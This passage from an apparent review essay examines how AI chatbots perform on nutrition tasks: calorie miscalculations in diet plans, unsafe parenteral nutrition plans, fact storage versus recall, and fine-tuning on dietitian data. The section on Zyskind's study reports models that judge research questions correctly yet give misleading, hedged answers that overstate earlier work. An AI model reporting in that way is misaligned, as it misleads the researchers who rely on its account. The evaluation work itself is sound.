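Both studies compared the chatbots with an ideal answer, so they don't show whether a professional would have given better advice. Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses*, found the opposite. They took 100 questions that dietitians had answered on public websites and put them to GPT-4o in September 2024. Eight practising American dietitians, who did not know who or what had written the answers, rated each one from 1 to 5 for quality and empathy and gave it an overall score out of 100.

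GPT-4o scored much higher than the dietitians, with 4.48 against 2.56 for quality, 4.62 against 3.21 for empathy and 91 against 67 overall. The raters considered 96% of its answers good or very good in quality, compared with 3% of the dietitians'. Length does not explain the gap, since both sets of answers averaged about 250 words.

The study's design weakens the comparison. Four of the raters saw only GPT-4o's answers and the other four saw only the dietitians', so no rater compared the two. If the dietitians' raters were stricter, that would have widened the gap. The instructions also defined quality as a combination of clinical accuracy, readability and usefulness, and the raters did not record factual errors. Ayres and colleagues point out that the dietitians wrote for public forums, where brevity and an informal tone are normal, and had not expected anyone to grade their answers. A figure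 as low as 3% is hard to accept as a measure of what dietitians know.

The result is good evidence that GPT-4o could already answer common questions in a way dietitians approve of, but weak evidence that it made fewer mistakes. This is especially true of mistakes that nobody can spot just by reading, which are common in diet plans.

### Diet plans that have to add up

In March 2026, Çalık, Demiray and colleagues, in *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, asked four chatbots to write three-day diets for six real patients at a clinic in Türkiye. The patients had polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal and metabolic disorder in which diet is part of the treatment. The researchers gave the chatbots each woman's measurements and laboratory results, and asked for the weight of every food and the nutrient totals for each day.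 They made each request three times, which produced 216 daily menus.

A dietitian who did not know which chatbot had written each menu then entered its foods and weights into professional nutrition software. This gave two figures for every nutrient, one stated in the plan and one calculated from the foods. Two independent dietitians also scored the first plan for each patient on ten criteria, including the quality of the fats and carbohydrates, the fit with the patient's laboratory results and the clarity of the text. The table shows averages for the first plans and the median expert score out of 100.

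| Chatbot | Energy stated (kcal) | Energy calculated (kcal) | Fat stated (g) | Fat calculated (g) | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,624 | 1,808 | 62 | 89 | 92.5 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 1,593 | 1,711 | 64 | 85 | 83.8 |
| Mistral 2.0 | 1,553 | 1,493 | 63 | 70 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,539 | 1,008 | 63 | 47 | 62.5 |

Claude's plans received the highest expert score, but they miscalculated the fat in the menu. They stated 62 grams, which at about 9 kcal per gram would provide 34% of the stated energy, within the usual recommendation of 20% to 35%. The foods on the menu contained 89 grams, which is 44% of the energy they supplied. A patient who followed the menu would eat a high-fat diet, although the stated totals indicated a moderate one.

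Gemini's error was larger and potentially more dangerous. Its menus supplied about a third less energy than stated, and all six plans the dietitians checked fell below 1,200 kcal a day, a level that calls for professional supervision. At 4 kcal per gram for protein and carbohydrate and 9 for fat, Gemini's stated amounts come to about 1,520 kcal, close to the 1,539 it gave, so only someone who looked up the foods would have found the error. Part of the gap may be measurement error, because portion sizes were unclear in three of the six plans.

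The four stated energy figures lie within 85 kcal of one another, while the calculated figures span 800 kcal. The models seem to have written down a plausible daily total for such a patient instead of adding up the menu, although Çalık and colleagues did not investigate the cause. The plans also changed from one request to the next. Across the three repeats, only ChatGPT's plans were even moderately consistent in their nutrients.

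Dobrowolski (2026), in *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, tested whether chatbot-written diet plans contain the energy the user requested. In May 2026 he had ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft 365 Copilot each write 35-day plans for a healthy young adult in Poland, at 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 kcal a day. All nine plans fell short, by an average of 284 to 546 kcal a day. At the 2,000 kcal target, ChatGPT's menus averaged 1,711 kcal, and only 9 of the 35 days came within 10% of the target. Dobrowolski thinks that missing fats, including some of the fat used for cooking, explain much of the shortfall.

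The food in the same plans contained less vitamin D than the Polish standard of 15 micrograms on all 315 days, typically between 2.5 and 4 micrograms. This shortfall is less serious than it looks, because people get most of their vitamin D from sunlight and Polish guidance recommends a supplement. A dietitian would add a sentence about supplements and leave the menu unchanged. Other shortfalls did come from the choice of food. At 2,000 kcal, Gemini's menus contained too little folate on 63% of days, compared with 9% for ChatGPT's.

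### Whether a calculator removes the error

Çalık and colleagues recommend having the model propose the menu and using software linked to a food database to calculate the nutrients. They did not test such a system, and neither did any of the other diet-plan studies described here. Their results allow a reasonable guess about what it would fix.

Calculating a plan's totals with software and a food database should remove most of the error in them, if the plan gives clear weights and the database contains the dishes. The user would then see that Gemini's menu supplied 1,008 kcal, but the menu would stay the same until someone or something compared that figure with a target and revised the food. The software would reveal low vitamin D only if its designers had set it to check that nutrient, and it could not identify a supplement as the remedy.

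A study of a stricter diet suggests that a model can total nutrients correctly and still write a plan that doesn't meet the prescription. People with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. Too much of it harms the brain and too little impairs growth, so doctors prescribe a specific amount. *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans* describes 48 one-day plans that ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 wrote in February 2026 for eight simulated patients. In 36 of them, the food supplied less phenylalanine than prescribed, even though the nutrient totals stated in the plans did not differ significantly from the calculated ones.

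With only eight patients, a test could easily miss a real difference, and the errors in individual plans varied widely. Still, the models mostly erred in the same direction on the most important nutrient, and a more accurate total would not by itself have changed the food in the plans. Specialist dietitians gave higher ratings when prompts spelled out the clinical requirements than when prompts were short. This suggests that telling the model which constraint it has to meet is part of the remedy.

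### Feeding patients through a vein

The hardest of these tests concerns total parenteral nutrition, in which a patient who cannot absorb food receives all nourishment as a liquid through a vein. The prescription has to specify energy, protein, sugar, fat, fluid, vitamins, trace elements such as zinc, and electrolytes (dissolved salts such as potassium). It must also account for how well the patient's organs work. For example, someone whose kidneys have failed cannot get rid of excess potassium, which can stop the heart.

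For *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots' performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition*, Alomair (2026) wrote ten simulated intensive-care cases and gave them to the free versions of four chatbots in June 2026. Copilot declined to write a plan for any patient. ChatGPT (running GPT-5.3), Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity each wrote ten plans. All 30 had at least one error that Alomair classed as major or critical, and in seven the worst error was potentially fatal or permanently disabling. He rejected 19 outright.

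The chatbots did reasonably well on protein, sugar and fat, for which a range of values was acceptable, but badly on the smaller components. Electrolytes were wrong or missing in 27 plans, the dose of trace elements was right in only two, and the dose of vitamins was right in only one. When a plan gave a potassium figure, it was typically double the figure in the reference plan, and six plans included high doses for patients with poor kidney function or on dialysis. The energy figures were typically 47% too high, whereas the ordinary diet plans mostly supplied too little energy, so no single correction would work for both tasks.

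ChatGPT wrote the most complete plans and had the fewest rejected (three out of ten), but it also made three of the seven critical errors. The other chatbots left out many of the doses, but a pharmacist can at least see when a dose is missing. Completeness is therefore a doubtful measure of safety here.

Alomair wrote the cases and the reference plans and did all the rating, so there is no check on his judgement. His categories also conflict. He defines a major concern as one that could cause significant harm or needs substantial correction, and he found at least one in every plan, yet he lists three plans as acceptable without modification. The omissions are stronger evidence, because another reader could count them. Trace elements or vitamins were missing from 19 plans, and 14 plans left out patient monitoring. The prompt was a single sentence plus the patient's data, and the median answer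 was between 112 and 153 words long, so a more detailed request might have produced some of the missing items.

This study and the vegan one tested Gemini 3.5 Flash a month apart. The raters judged 46 of its 58 answers about vegan diets safe, whereas Alomair rejected seven of its ten intravenous plans. The raters and standards differed, and Zhou and colleagues had switched on an extended reasoning mode. But such a large difference is still good evidence that the task matters at least as much as the model.

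### Small samples and old models

Most of these studies used few cases: six patients for the Turkish diet plans, ten for intravenous feeding and ten nutrition prompts in the *BMJ Open* audit. Two tests of retrieval and fine-tuning in nutrition used only 30 questions each. Samples this small can show that a failure is common, as when all 30 of 30 plans are faulty, but they can't show that it is rare. A model that gets one answer in ten wrong has a 35% chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly, and about a 4% chance of answering 30 in a row correctly.

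Publication has also been slow. Bragazzi and colleagues tested four chatbots in January 2024 and published in December 2025, by which time newer models had replaced all four. The comparison with dietitians appeared 17 months after testing, and the *BMJ Open* audit appeared after 14 months. The studies that ran their tests between March and June 2026 were published faster, within two to six months.

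However, a recent test may still use an older model. Dobrowolski tested Gemini in May 2026 with a free account that ran version 2.5 Flash, while Zhou and colleagues tested version 3.5 Flash the same month. His results are relevant to the many people who use free accounts, but they do not show what Google's best model could do. None of these studies observed people acting on the advice.

PubMed, the main index of medical research, appears to contain no nutrition test of models released in the second half of 2026. Existing results don't show how those models would do, and the quickest way to find out is to repeat a test. Zhou and colleagues published all 58 of their questions with reference answers, and Dobrowolski published his prompts and nutrient data. A repeat could sensibly start with the 14 questions that produced every unsafe answer about vegan diets, and with some diet plans, for which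 the tester would recalculate the totals from the food.

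## Finding out why a model got it wrong

Two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Suppose each writes a vegan meal plan that supplies no vitamin B12. There are four likely causes:

- The model never stored the fact that vegans need a supplement, because its training text seldom or never mentioned it.
- It stored the fact but does not recall it when someone asks for a meal plan.
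- It recalled the fact but reasoned badly from it, for example by counting a food that contains too little B12.
- It judges correctly, when asked, that the plan lacks B12, but its ordinary answer leaves this out.

The remedy depends on the cause. Adding nutrition texts to the training data does little if the model has already learned the fact, and supplying a document does little if the model reads documents correctly but then writes a misleading summary. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between causes, so the tester has to ask again in other ways to find the cause.

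### Facts that are missing and facts that are out of reach

For several years the usual explanation was that models never learn rare facts (long-tail knowledge). In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. A document counted as relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

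People who could read the background text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions for which they had removed many documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the difference. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe a likely mechanism in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. Each appearance of a fact shifts the model's parameters a little, so a rare fact produces few shifts, and later text can overwrite them.

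On this view, the remedy is either a much larger model or retrieval, which means finding documents relevant to a question and adding them to the model's input. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. Giving the model the right Wikipedia paragraph worked far better and helped most on the rarest facts.

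More recent work suggests that the largest models do store most such facts. In February 2026, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated storage from recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models ten questions about each, eight times per question. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

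and a model passes if g(q) is above 0.5. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that recreate the setting in which it probably met the fact during training. In one task, the model continues a Wikipedia passage that the researchers cut off just before the answer. In the other, a question follows the same passage. A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four of another set of questions, which come without the passage. Two of these follow the order of the original sentence (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions.

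The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts without extended reasoning, the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. With extended reasoning, that share fell to 11% or 12%. Increasing a model's size improved encoding more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while facts that it had encoded but could not recall caused a growing share of the errors.

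Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because passing one of two tasks is easier than passing four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would count as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but knowing only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even if storage and recall were the same thing. Extended reasoning provides better evidence for the distinction between storage and recall. It recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a reasoning model had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those it had not encoded. The models had no search tool, so the reasoning brought in no new information. Some of the recovered answers could be inferences from other facts, but the questions did not require a chain of deductions.

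A model can score well on multiple-choice exams and still recall facts poorly in free-form answers. Most models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they only had to pick it from a list. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that a model's score on open trivia questions fell from 65% to 44% after developers fine-tuned it on one field, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady.

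In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked inside small open models, of up to 14 billion parameters, for right answers the models had failed to give. A model computes its prediction in a series of layers and ends with a score for every token. In a substantial share of failures, the researchers could decode the first token of the right answer from the middle layers, although another token scored higher at the end. Changing only the format of the prompt sometimes produced the right answer. When they raised the right token's score to a level typical of successful answers, it became the top-scoring token in the majority of failures in most of the models. But most of the full answers were still wrong, so finding a trace of the right answer inside a model doesn't show that the model can give it.

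These results may not carry over to specialised papers. Wikipedia is a prominent source that developers tend to include in training, whereas a dose reported in one trial of 60 patients may appear in a single document. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used more obscure material, starting from web pages that a standard quality filter would have discarded. The three strongest models they tested failed completely on only 2% to 3% of 1,094 questions. However, the researchers kept a question only if authoritative public sources, such as Wikipedia, also supported the answers, which excludes the most obscure facts.

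Each of their questions had at least two documented answers because sources disagreed. For example, some give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Even the best model, Kimi K3, gave every documented answer only 52.4% of the time, and otherwise it usually gave only one. This matters in nutrition, where official verdicts change and differ between countries. A model may have stored both the old and new verdicts on red meat but report only the one repeated more often in its training text.

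### When the fact is available but the reasoning fails

A model can use information poorly even when it is in the prompt. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt included the patient's symptoms and signs. The models may not have stored what the disease looks like, may not have recalled it, or may have failed to match it to the patient, and the 60% figure doesn't show which.

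Adding worked examples to the prompt can help separate these possibilities. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes models that could state what a character in a story believed but had trouble drawing further conclusions from that belief. With examples, a Qwen model's accuracy on multi-step questions rose from 38.0% to 66.5%, and a Llama model's from 40.9% to 61.5%. No parameters changed, so much of the failure was not a fixed limit of the model. However, the examples may have taught the method as well as prompting the model to use it.

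*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three explanations for such gaps between knowledge and performance. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unless prompted, or it may contain the relevant information without that information affecting its behaviour. If the model succeeds when given examples or step-by-step prompts, the second explanation is more likely. The third is still possible, because a prompt can also create a missing link between the information and the behaviour.

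Asking a model about each step of a problem separately may not show which step went wrong. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) tested models on predicting physical events and on five simpler tasks covering the perception and knowledge that the predictions seemed to require. Predictions were hardly better, and sometimes worse, when a model passed all five simpler tests, and most correct predictions came from models that had failed one or two. A model may reach the right answer by a shortcut that skips the steps a person would take. It is safer to keep the original question and change the conditions around it.

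### Right judgement, misleading answer

The models that were swayed by spin in cancer abstracts, even though they could detect it when asked, had a reporting gap. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, measured such gaps in six leading systems. He took 40 research questions from papers accepted at a 2026 conference on language models. The papers appeared after the systems were trained, and he kept them out of the search results, so the correct answer was that nobody had yet studied the question.

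Each system first received an ordinary request from a researcher who was about to start a project and wanted to know whether the question had already been studied. In a fresh session, with the same retrieved papers, it then had to answer yes or no. Two AI models labelled each ordinary answer as "studied", "hedged" or "open". An answer was "open" only if it said plainly that the question was unstudied and its account of earlier work agreed. With J for the forced judgement and C for the label of the ordinary answer, the reporting gap in percentage points is

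Δ = 100 × [Pr(J = no) − Pr(C = open)].

GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The table gives percentages of the 40 questions. For the last two columns, every system received the same list of papers.

| System | Judged open | Said so plainly | Gap (points) | Plain answers, same papers | Plain answers after repair, same papers |
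|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98 | 8 | 90 | 30 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 38 | 62 | 57 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 35 | 57 | 38 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 70 | 30 | 72 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98 | 68 | 30 | 75 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 48 | 30 | 42 | 85 |

The correct answer to all 40 questions was no, so a system that always answered no would also do well. Zyskind therefore ran a second test that mixed studied and unstudied questions, and the systems' judgements were 89% to 99% accurate. In ordinary answers, the systems failed mostly on unstudied questions. When a paper had already answered the question, they said so plainly in 88% to 100% of those answers.

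Hedging is sometimes fair, because an open question may be mostly answered already. But the ordinary answers exaggerated how much earlier papers had done. For the 40 conference questions, they described a cited paper as answering or nearly answering the question 43 times, and a separate check found 34 of those descriptions wrong. When the systems checked the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions. Closely related work seems to trigger the hedging. In a further test, replacing the closest paper with one that only shared the topic cut hedged answers from 61% to 33%, while the systems still judged nearly all the questions open.

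The gap was generally larger in more capable models. Across 22 models given the same papers, its rank correlation with a general capability index was +0.81 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.94). Some of this is arithmetic, because a weak model that wrongly says open questions have been studied has little room for a gap. But on the conference questions, the share of plain answers itself fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.75. Among the 16 current models alone, the correlation between capability and the gap was weaker and much less certain, at +0.59 (0.07 to 0.89).

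A fixed template repairs the problem without any training. It states the model's own yes-or-no judgement first, then uses the model's separate check of the closest paper to explain what that paper leaves unanswered, and lists the other papers as related work. The template raised GPT-6 Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95% when the model used papers it had found itself. When all six systems used the same papers, the overall share rose from 52% to 92%. Asking the models to state their judgement first, without the template, raised it only to 63%, because the text that followed made the question sound partly answered again. The template repeats any mistaken judgement, which is why Claude Fable 5.1 reached only 82%.

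Nearly all the questions came from machine learning, and AI models did most of the labelling and checking. AI models also read the answers in place of researchers. The repaired answers substantially changed the advice given by one pair of these models, but left the other pair's almost the same overall. We therefore don't know whether answers about nutrition show gaps of this size, but the method is easy to copy. A tester could ask for ordinary advice about a supplement, then ask in a new session whether the evidence shows that it works, and count how often the two answers disagree.

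### A diagnostic procedure

These studies suggest asking for the same thing in five ways. Each version needs a fresh session so that one answer cannot influence the next. Each also needs several runs because answers vary; Calderon and colleagues used eight.

1. Supply the passage in which the fact originally appeared, cut it off just before the answer and have the model continue, with extended reasoning off.
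2. Ask for the fact directly, without the passage, and include a reversed version of the question.
3. Repeat the direct question, and the original question that the model got wrong, with extended reasoning on.
4. Place the source in the model's input and ask the original question again.
5. Force a yes or no on the point that the ordinary answer got wrong.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
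|---|---|---|
| Fails to complete the passage or answer directly, but succeeds with the source supplied | The model never stored the fact | Retrieval, or further training on the field's texts |
| Completes the passage but fails the direct question, and often succeeds with extended reasoning | It stored the fact but does not recall it | Extended reasoning, more context in the question, or retrieval |
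| States the fact but gets the case wrong, in both the ordinary answer and the forced one, even with the source supplied | The reasoning failed | Worked examples, explicit steps or a calculator |
| Gives the right yes or no but a wrong or vague ordinary answer | It judged rightly and reported badly | Separate the judgement from the writing, then build the answer from the judgement |

The fourth version is needed because extended reasoning can improve both recall and reasoning, so if a model succeeds with it, we cannot tell which had failed before. If the source is supplied, the model does not have to recall the fact, so any remaining error has another cause.

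The yes-or-no version needs controls. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, invented more than 60,000 plausible terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", and asked six small open models about them. The models wrongly treated the terms as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. The second question presupposes that the term exists, so part of the difference comes from that hint rather than the format. Models that were better at rejecting invented terms also tended to reject more real ones. A tester should therefore include questions whose correct answer is yes, and avoid wording that hints at the answer.

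In this illustrative example with invented results, a user eats one 50-gram bacon sandwich a week and asks how much this raises the risk of bowel cancer. The model answers 18%, which is the increase for eating 50 grams a day. As worked out earlier, the increase for one sandwich a week is under 3%.

The tester first gives the model the cancer agency's announcement up to the figure, and the model completes it with "18%" in all eight runs. The tester then asks directly what 50 grams of processed meat a day does to the risk, and the model again says 18% every time. It also answers correctly when the question is reversed to ask what daily amount goes with an 18% increase. The model has therefore stored the fact and can recall it, so fine-tuning it on more articles about processed meat would be a waste of effort.

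Next, the tester includes the announcement and repeats the sandwich question. The model still answers 18% in six of eight runs. With extended reasoning, it gets the dose right in five of eight. This looks like a reasoning failure, but the tester must ask the forced question before concluding that. The question is whether one such sandwich a week raises the risk by more than 10%, wording that does not reveal that the dose is the problem. The tester also asks about a sandwich every day as a control.

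If the model answers yes for both the weekly and the daily sandwich, it is ignoring the dose and should be instructed to convert the amount to grams per day before using the figure. If it answers no for the weekly sandwich and yes for the daily one, it can take account of the dose but repeats the familiar figure in ordinary advice. In that case, the system should get the model's judgement first and base the advice on it. The tester would repeat this with other foods and doses, because one question cannot show which pattern is typical of the model.

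A model may also get a fact wrong for more than one reason. It may rarely recall the fact and also reason badly from it when it does, in which case fixing the recall will expose the reasoning problem. It therefore makes sense to repeat the whole procedure after each fix.

### From errors to a lack of understanding

People often take errors like these as proof that language models do not understand what they write. This argument requires that models state an idea correctly and then fail to use it, that a person who understood the idea would not fail in that way, and that what would show a lack of understanding in a person also shows it in a model.

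There is good evidence that language models, at least older ones, can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not. When the models had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, the published failure rate was 55%, but on a scale where guessing scores 100%. The plain error rate was about 28%.

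The researchers also had models judge examples they had produced themselves. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on a scale where 0 means a model always agreed with itself and 1 is no better than chance. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Extended reasoning may therefore remove most of the self-contradiction, but it did not remove the other failures. DeepSeek-R1 still got 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

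The second premise holds for only some errors. Hardly anyone who can explain an ABAB rhyme would offer "out" and "soft" as a rhyming pair. But plenty of people who know the rules of chess cannot work out a few moves in their head, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. The cancer specialists who read spun abstracts also rated the treatments more highly, though by much less than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they did not give people the same tasks, so the size of the difference between people and models is unknown.

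The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which their own theory gives a reason to doubt. An exam can test a person's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Let f\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and F<sub>h</sub> the set of interpretations that people hold. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that anyone who has an interpretation in F<sub>h</sub> and answers them all correctly must hold f\*. If models can misunderstand in ways outside F<sub>h</sub>, they can pass the keystone questions and still have the concept wrong. This is a strong argument against treating a dietitians' exam as proof of competence. But if a model's successes do not mean what a person's would, its failures may not either, and a model that classifies 72% of examples correctly, where guessing would get 50%, has learned something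 about the concept.

The four causes further weaken the third premise. A model that gives the right answer in one setting and the wrong one in another has not simply failed to learn the idea. It may still fall short of understanding, if that means being able to use an idea wherever it applies, but tests can measure how far short it falls.

### Whether right answers count

Some critics hold that even correct answers are not evidence of understanding. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey by them, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, because its training data contains the expressions but not what speakers intend by them.

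Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. By studying the messages, it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other, and eventually it replies in that islander's place. It can manage small talk. But when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, or asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, the octopus doesn't know what the words refer to. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got a useless reply.

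Current models answer practical questions like that one sensibly, which counts against the prediction, though a defender could say that the training text now contains enough similar advice. More directly, the argument applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. Later training also uses rewards, and a reward that depends on whether a program runs correctly connects the text to something beyond it. Test scores can't settle whether that connection is enough for meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, which is a philosophical question.

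A related criticism, which matters a good deal in nutrition, is that models may repeat causal claims without understanding them. Observations alone cannot establish what causes what without assumptions about causes, but training text already contains causal statements that people have worked out. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) propose that models answer causal questions by reciting such statements. One can learn that temperature falls with altitude by measuring it on mountains or by reading it in an encyclopaedia, and they count only the first as understanding. In *Exploring the potential of large language models in nutrition behavior prediction*, Madhavan, Sahu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to claims such as "high sugar intake leads to obesity", which a model can repeat without representing how sugar causes obesity. They cite this limitation from earlier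 work and did not test it.

A more useful test of understanding is whether someone can judge a causal claim they have not met before. If understanding required learning from one's own trials, most dietitians would not understand most of nutrition, since they learned it from textbooks. On the papers about a virus and breast cancer, GPT-5 applied the criteria for causation about as strictly as the specialists, while two Gemini models were far too lenient. The Gemini models may have been reciting what they had learned, but recitation is a poor explanation for GPT-5's result.

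Mathematics provides a stronger counterexample to the claim that language models can only repeat what they have read, because models have produced proofs that nobody had written before. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and general-purpose models solved other open problems the same year. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that imitating step-by-step reasoning is itself a kind of reasoning if it produces new information. However, the proofs do not show that the same models will notice that a study of 60 young men provides little evidence about pregnant women.

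### Checkable and uncheckable questions

One explanation for this contrast is that models do well where a computer can check the answer and badly where it can't. A program can check a proof, so developers can reward correct proofs in training and discard failed ones afterwards. No program can determine whether dietary advice has the right emphasis for a worried patient.

Several results do not fit this simple division. Software can check the calories in a menu, yet Gemini's plans supplied about a third less energy than they stated. Rhymes are also easy to check. Conversely, no program can decide whether a research question is new, but leading systems judged this well when they had to answer yes or no. It may matter more whether anyone applied a check, in training or while the system was producing its answer. No study described here tested this directly.

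If this is right, a tester can help by breaking an open question into parts that can be checked. Zyskind's repair similarly replaces one free-form verdict with a yes-or-no judgement and a comparison with each paper. For the sandwich question, a program can convert 50 grams a week into a daily dose and calculate the increase in risk, and someone can check the 18% against the published source. A specialist would still have to decide whether an increase of under 3% is worth mentioning to the person who asked.

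## Fine-tuning a model on a specialised field

When a model lacks a field's facts, or has stored them but answers badly, a developer can train it further on material from that field. This training can change the model's vocabulary and format, its recall of stored facts, the facts it stores and the way it reasons. A few thousand examples can give a model a dietitian's tone, but teaching it new facts takes far more text and can make it wrong about things it used to get right. Training can also unintentionally weaken a model's reasoning.

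### Choosing a model and collecting examples

The developer first chooses a base model, from which training starts. The developer must be able to change its parameters, so it is usually an open-weight model or one whose owner offers fine-tuning as a service. It makes sense to test the base model on the target task before training, because any later improvement is measured against that score. It also makes sense to test a larger general-purpose model, which may do better with no extra training.

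The developer then needs training examples. A Chinese weight-loss service shows how these can go wrong. Users recorded their meals in a phone app, and 20 dietitians sent them comments. *Using Large Language Models to Generate Dietary Feedback Similar to Human Experts* (Dai, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the 7,305 meals with comments that remained after the researchers removed duplicates and personal details. They fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, to produce the comment when given the meal and some facts about the user.

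The dietitians' comments used for fine-tuning averaged only 40 characters. The fine-tuned model matched their tone well enough that no rater complained of robotic language, but it also copied their brevity. When someone trying to lose weight reported eating egg fried rice for breakfast, the model did not mention the fat. Four outside dietitians rated its comments as significantly less complete than those of human experts. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of what the examples contain, so if busy dietitians leave something out, the model learns to omit it too.

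To improve the training data, Dai and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a new comment for each meal, guided by five real comments on similar topics. The new comments averaged 125 characters. After the model was trained on them, its comments no longer differed significantly from the experts' in completeness, and the raters found them more useful than GPT-4's as templates for their own. The researchers concede that the raters may have preferred them for their familiar local style and not for better advice. The raters reported no false or contradictory statements from this model, but they saw its comments on only 20 meals, too few to show that such errors are rare.

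Anyone cleaning such data should therefore look for missing advice as well as duplicates and false statements. Developers also have to keep some examples out of the training set so they can test the model on new cases.

### Documents or example answers

The next choice is between continued pre-training, in which the model predicts the text of the field's documents, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it reproduces example answers. Both use the −log p penalty from ordinary pre-training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective for example answers as

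maximise Σ<sub>(x, y)</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>),

where x is the question, y the example answer and y<sub>t</sub> its token at position t. If x is a record of a lunch and y is "Add a vegetable", training raises the probability of "Add" after the record, then of "a" after the record and "Add", and so on. In continued pre-training there is no x, and every token of a document counts.

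Example answers are well suited to teaching a format or a fixed task. Gjorgjevikj, Martinc and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model called FoodyLLM on 225,000 question-answer pairs about food. It estimates the nutrients in a recipe, assigns the red, amber and green labels used on food packaging, and links food names to standard database terms. The researchers compared it with general-purpose models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0, which received either no examples or a few in the prompt. The F1 score in the table ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model gives wrong labels or misses right ones.

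| Task | General-purpose models | FoodyLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating nutrients (accuracy) | 0.43–0.63 | 0.91–0.97 |
| Traffic-light labels (F1) | 0.46–0.80 | 0.86–0.97 |
| Linking foods to terms, artificial text (F1) | 0.33–0.44 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Linking foods to terms, real text (F1) | 0.24–0.51 | 0.67–0.84 |

These are large gains on tasks with fixed answers in formats that general-purpose models rarely encounter. The lower scores on real text suggest that part of the gain depends on the test resembling the training data. None of the tasks involves advising a person, so the scores do not show that FoodyLLM would write a safer diet plan.

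Training on a field's documents is a good way to teach a model the field's facts and language, but it takes a lot of text. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), developers who continue pre-training in fields such as medicine or programming often use more than 100 billion tokens, and the standard method works poorly on small collections. A hospital's own dietary protocols would contain far fewer tokens.

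### All the weights or a small addition

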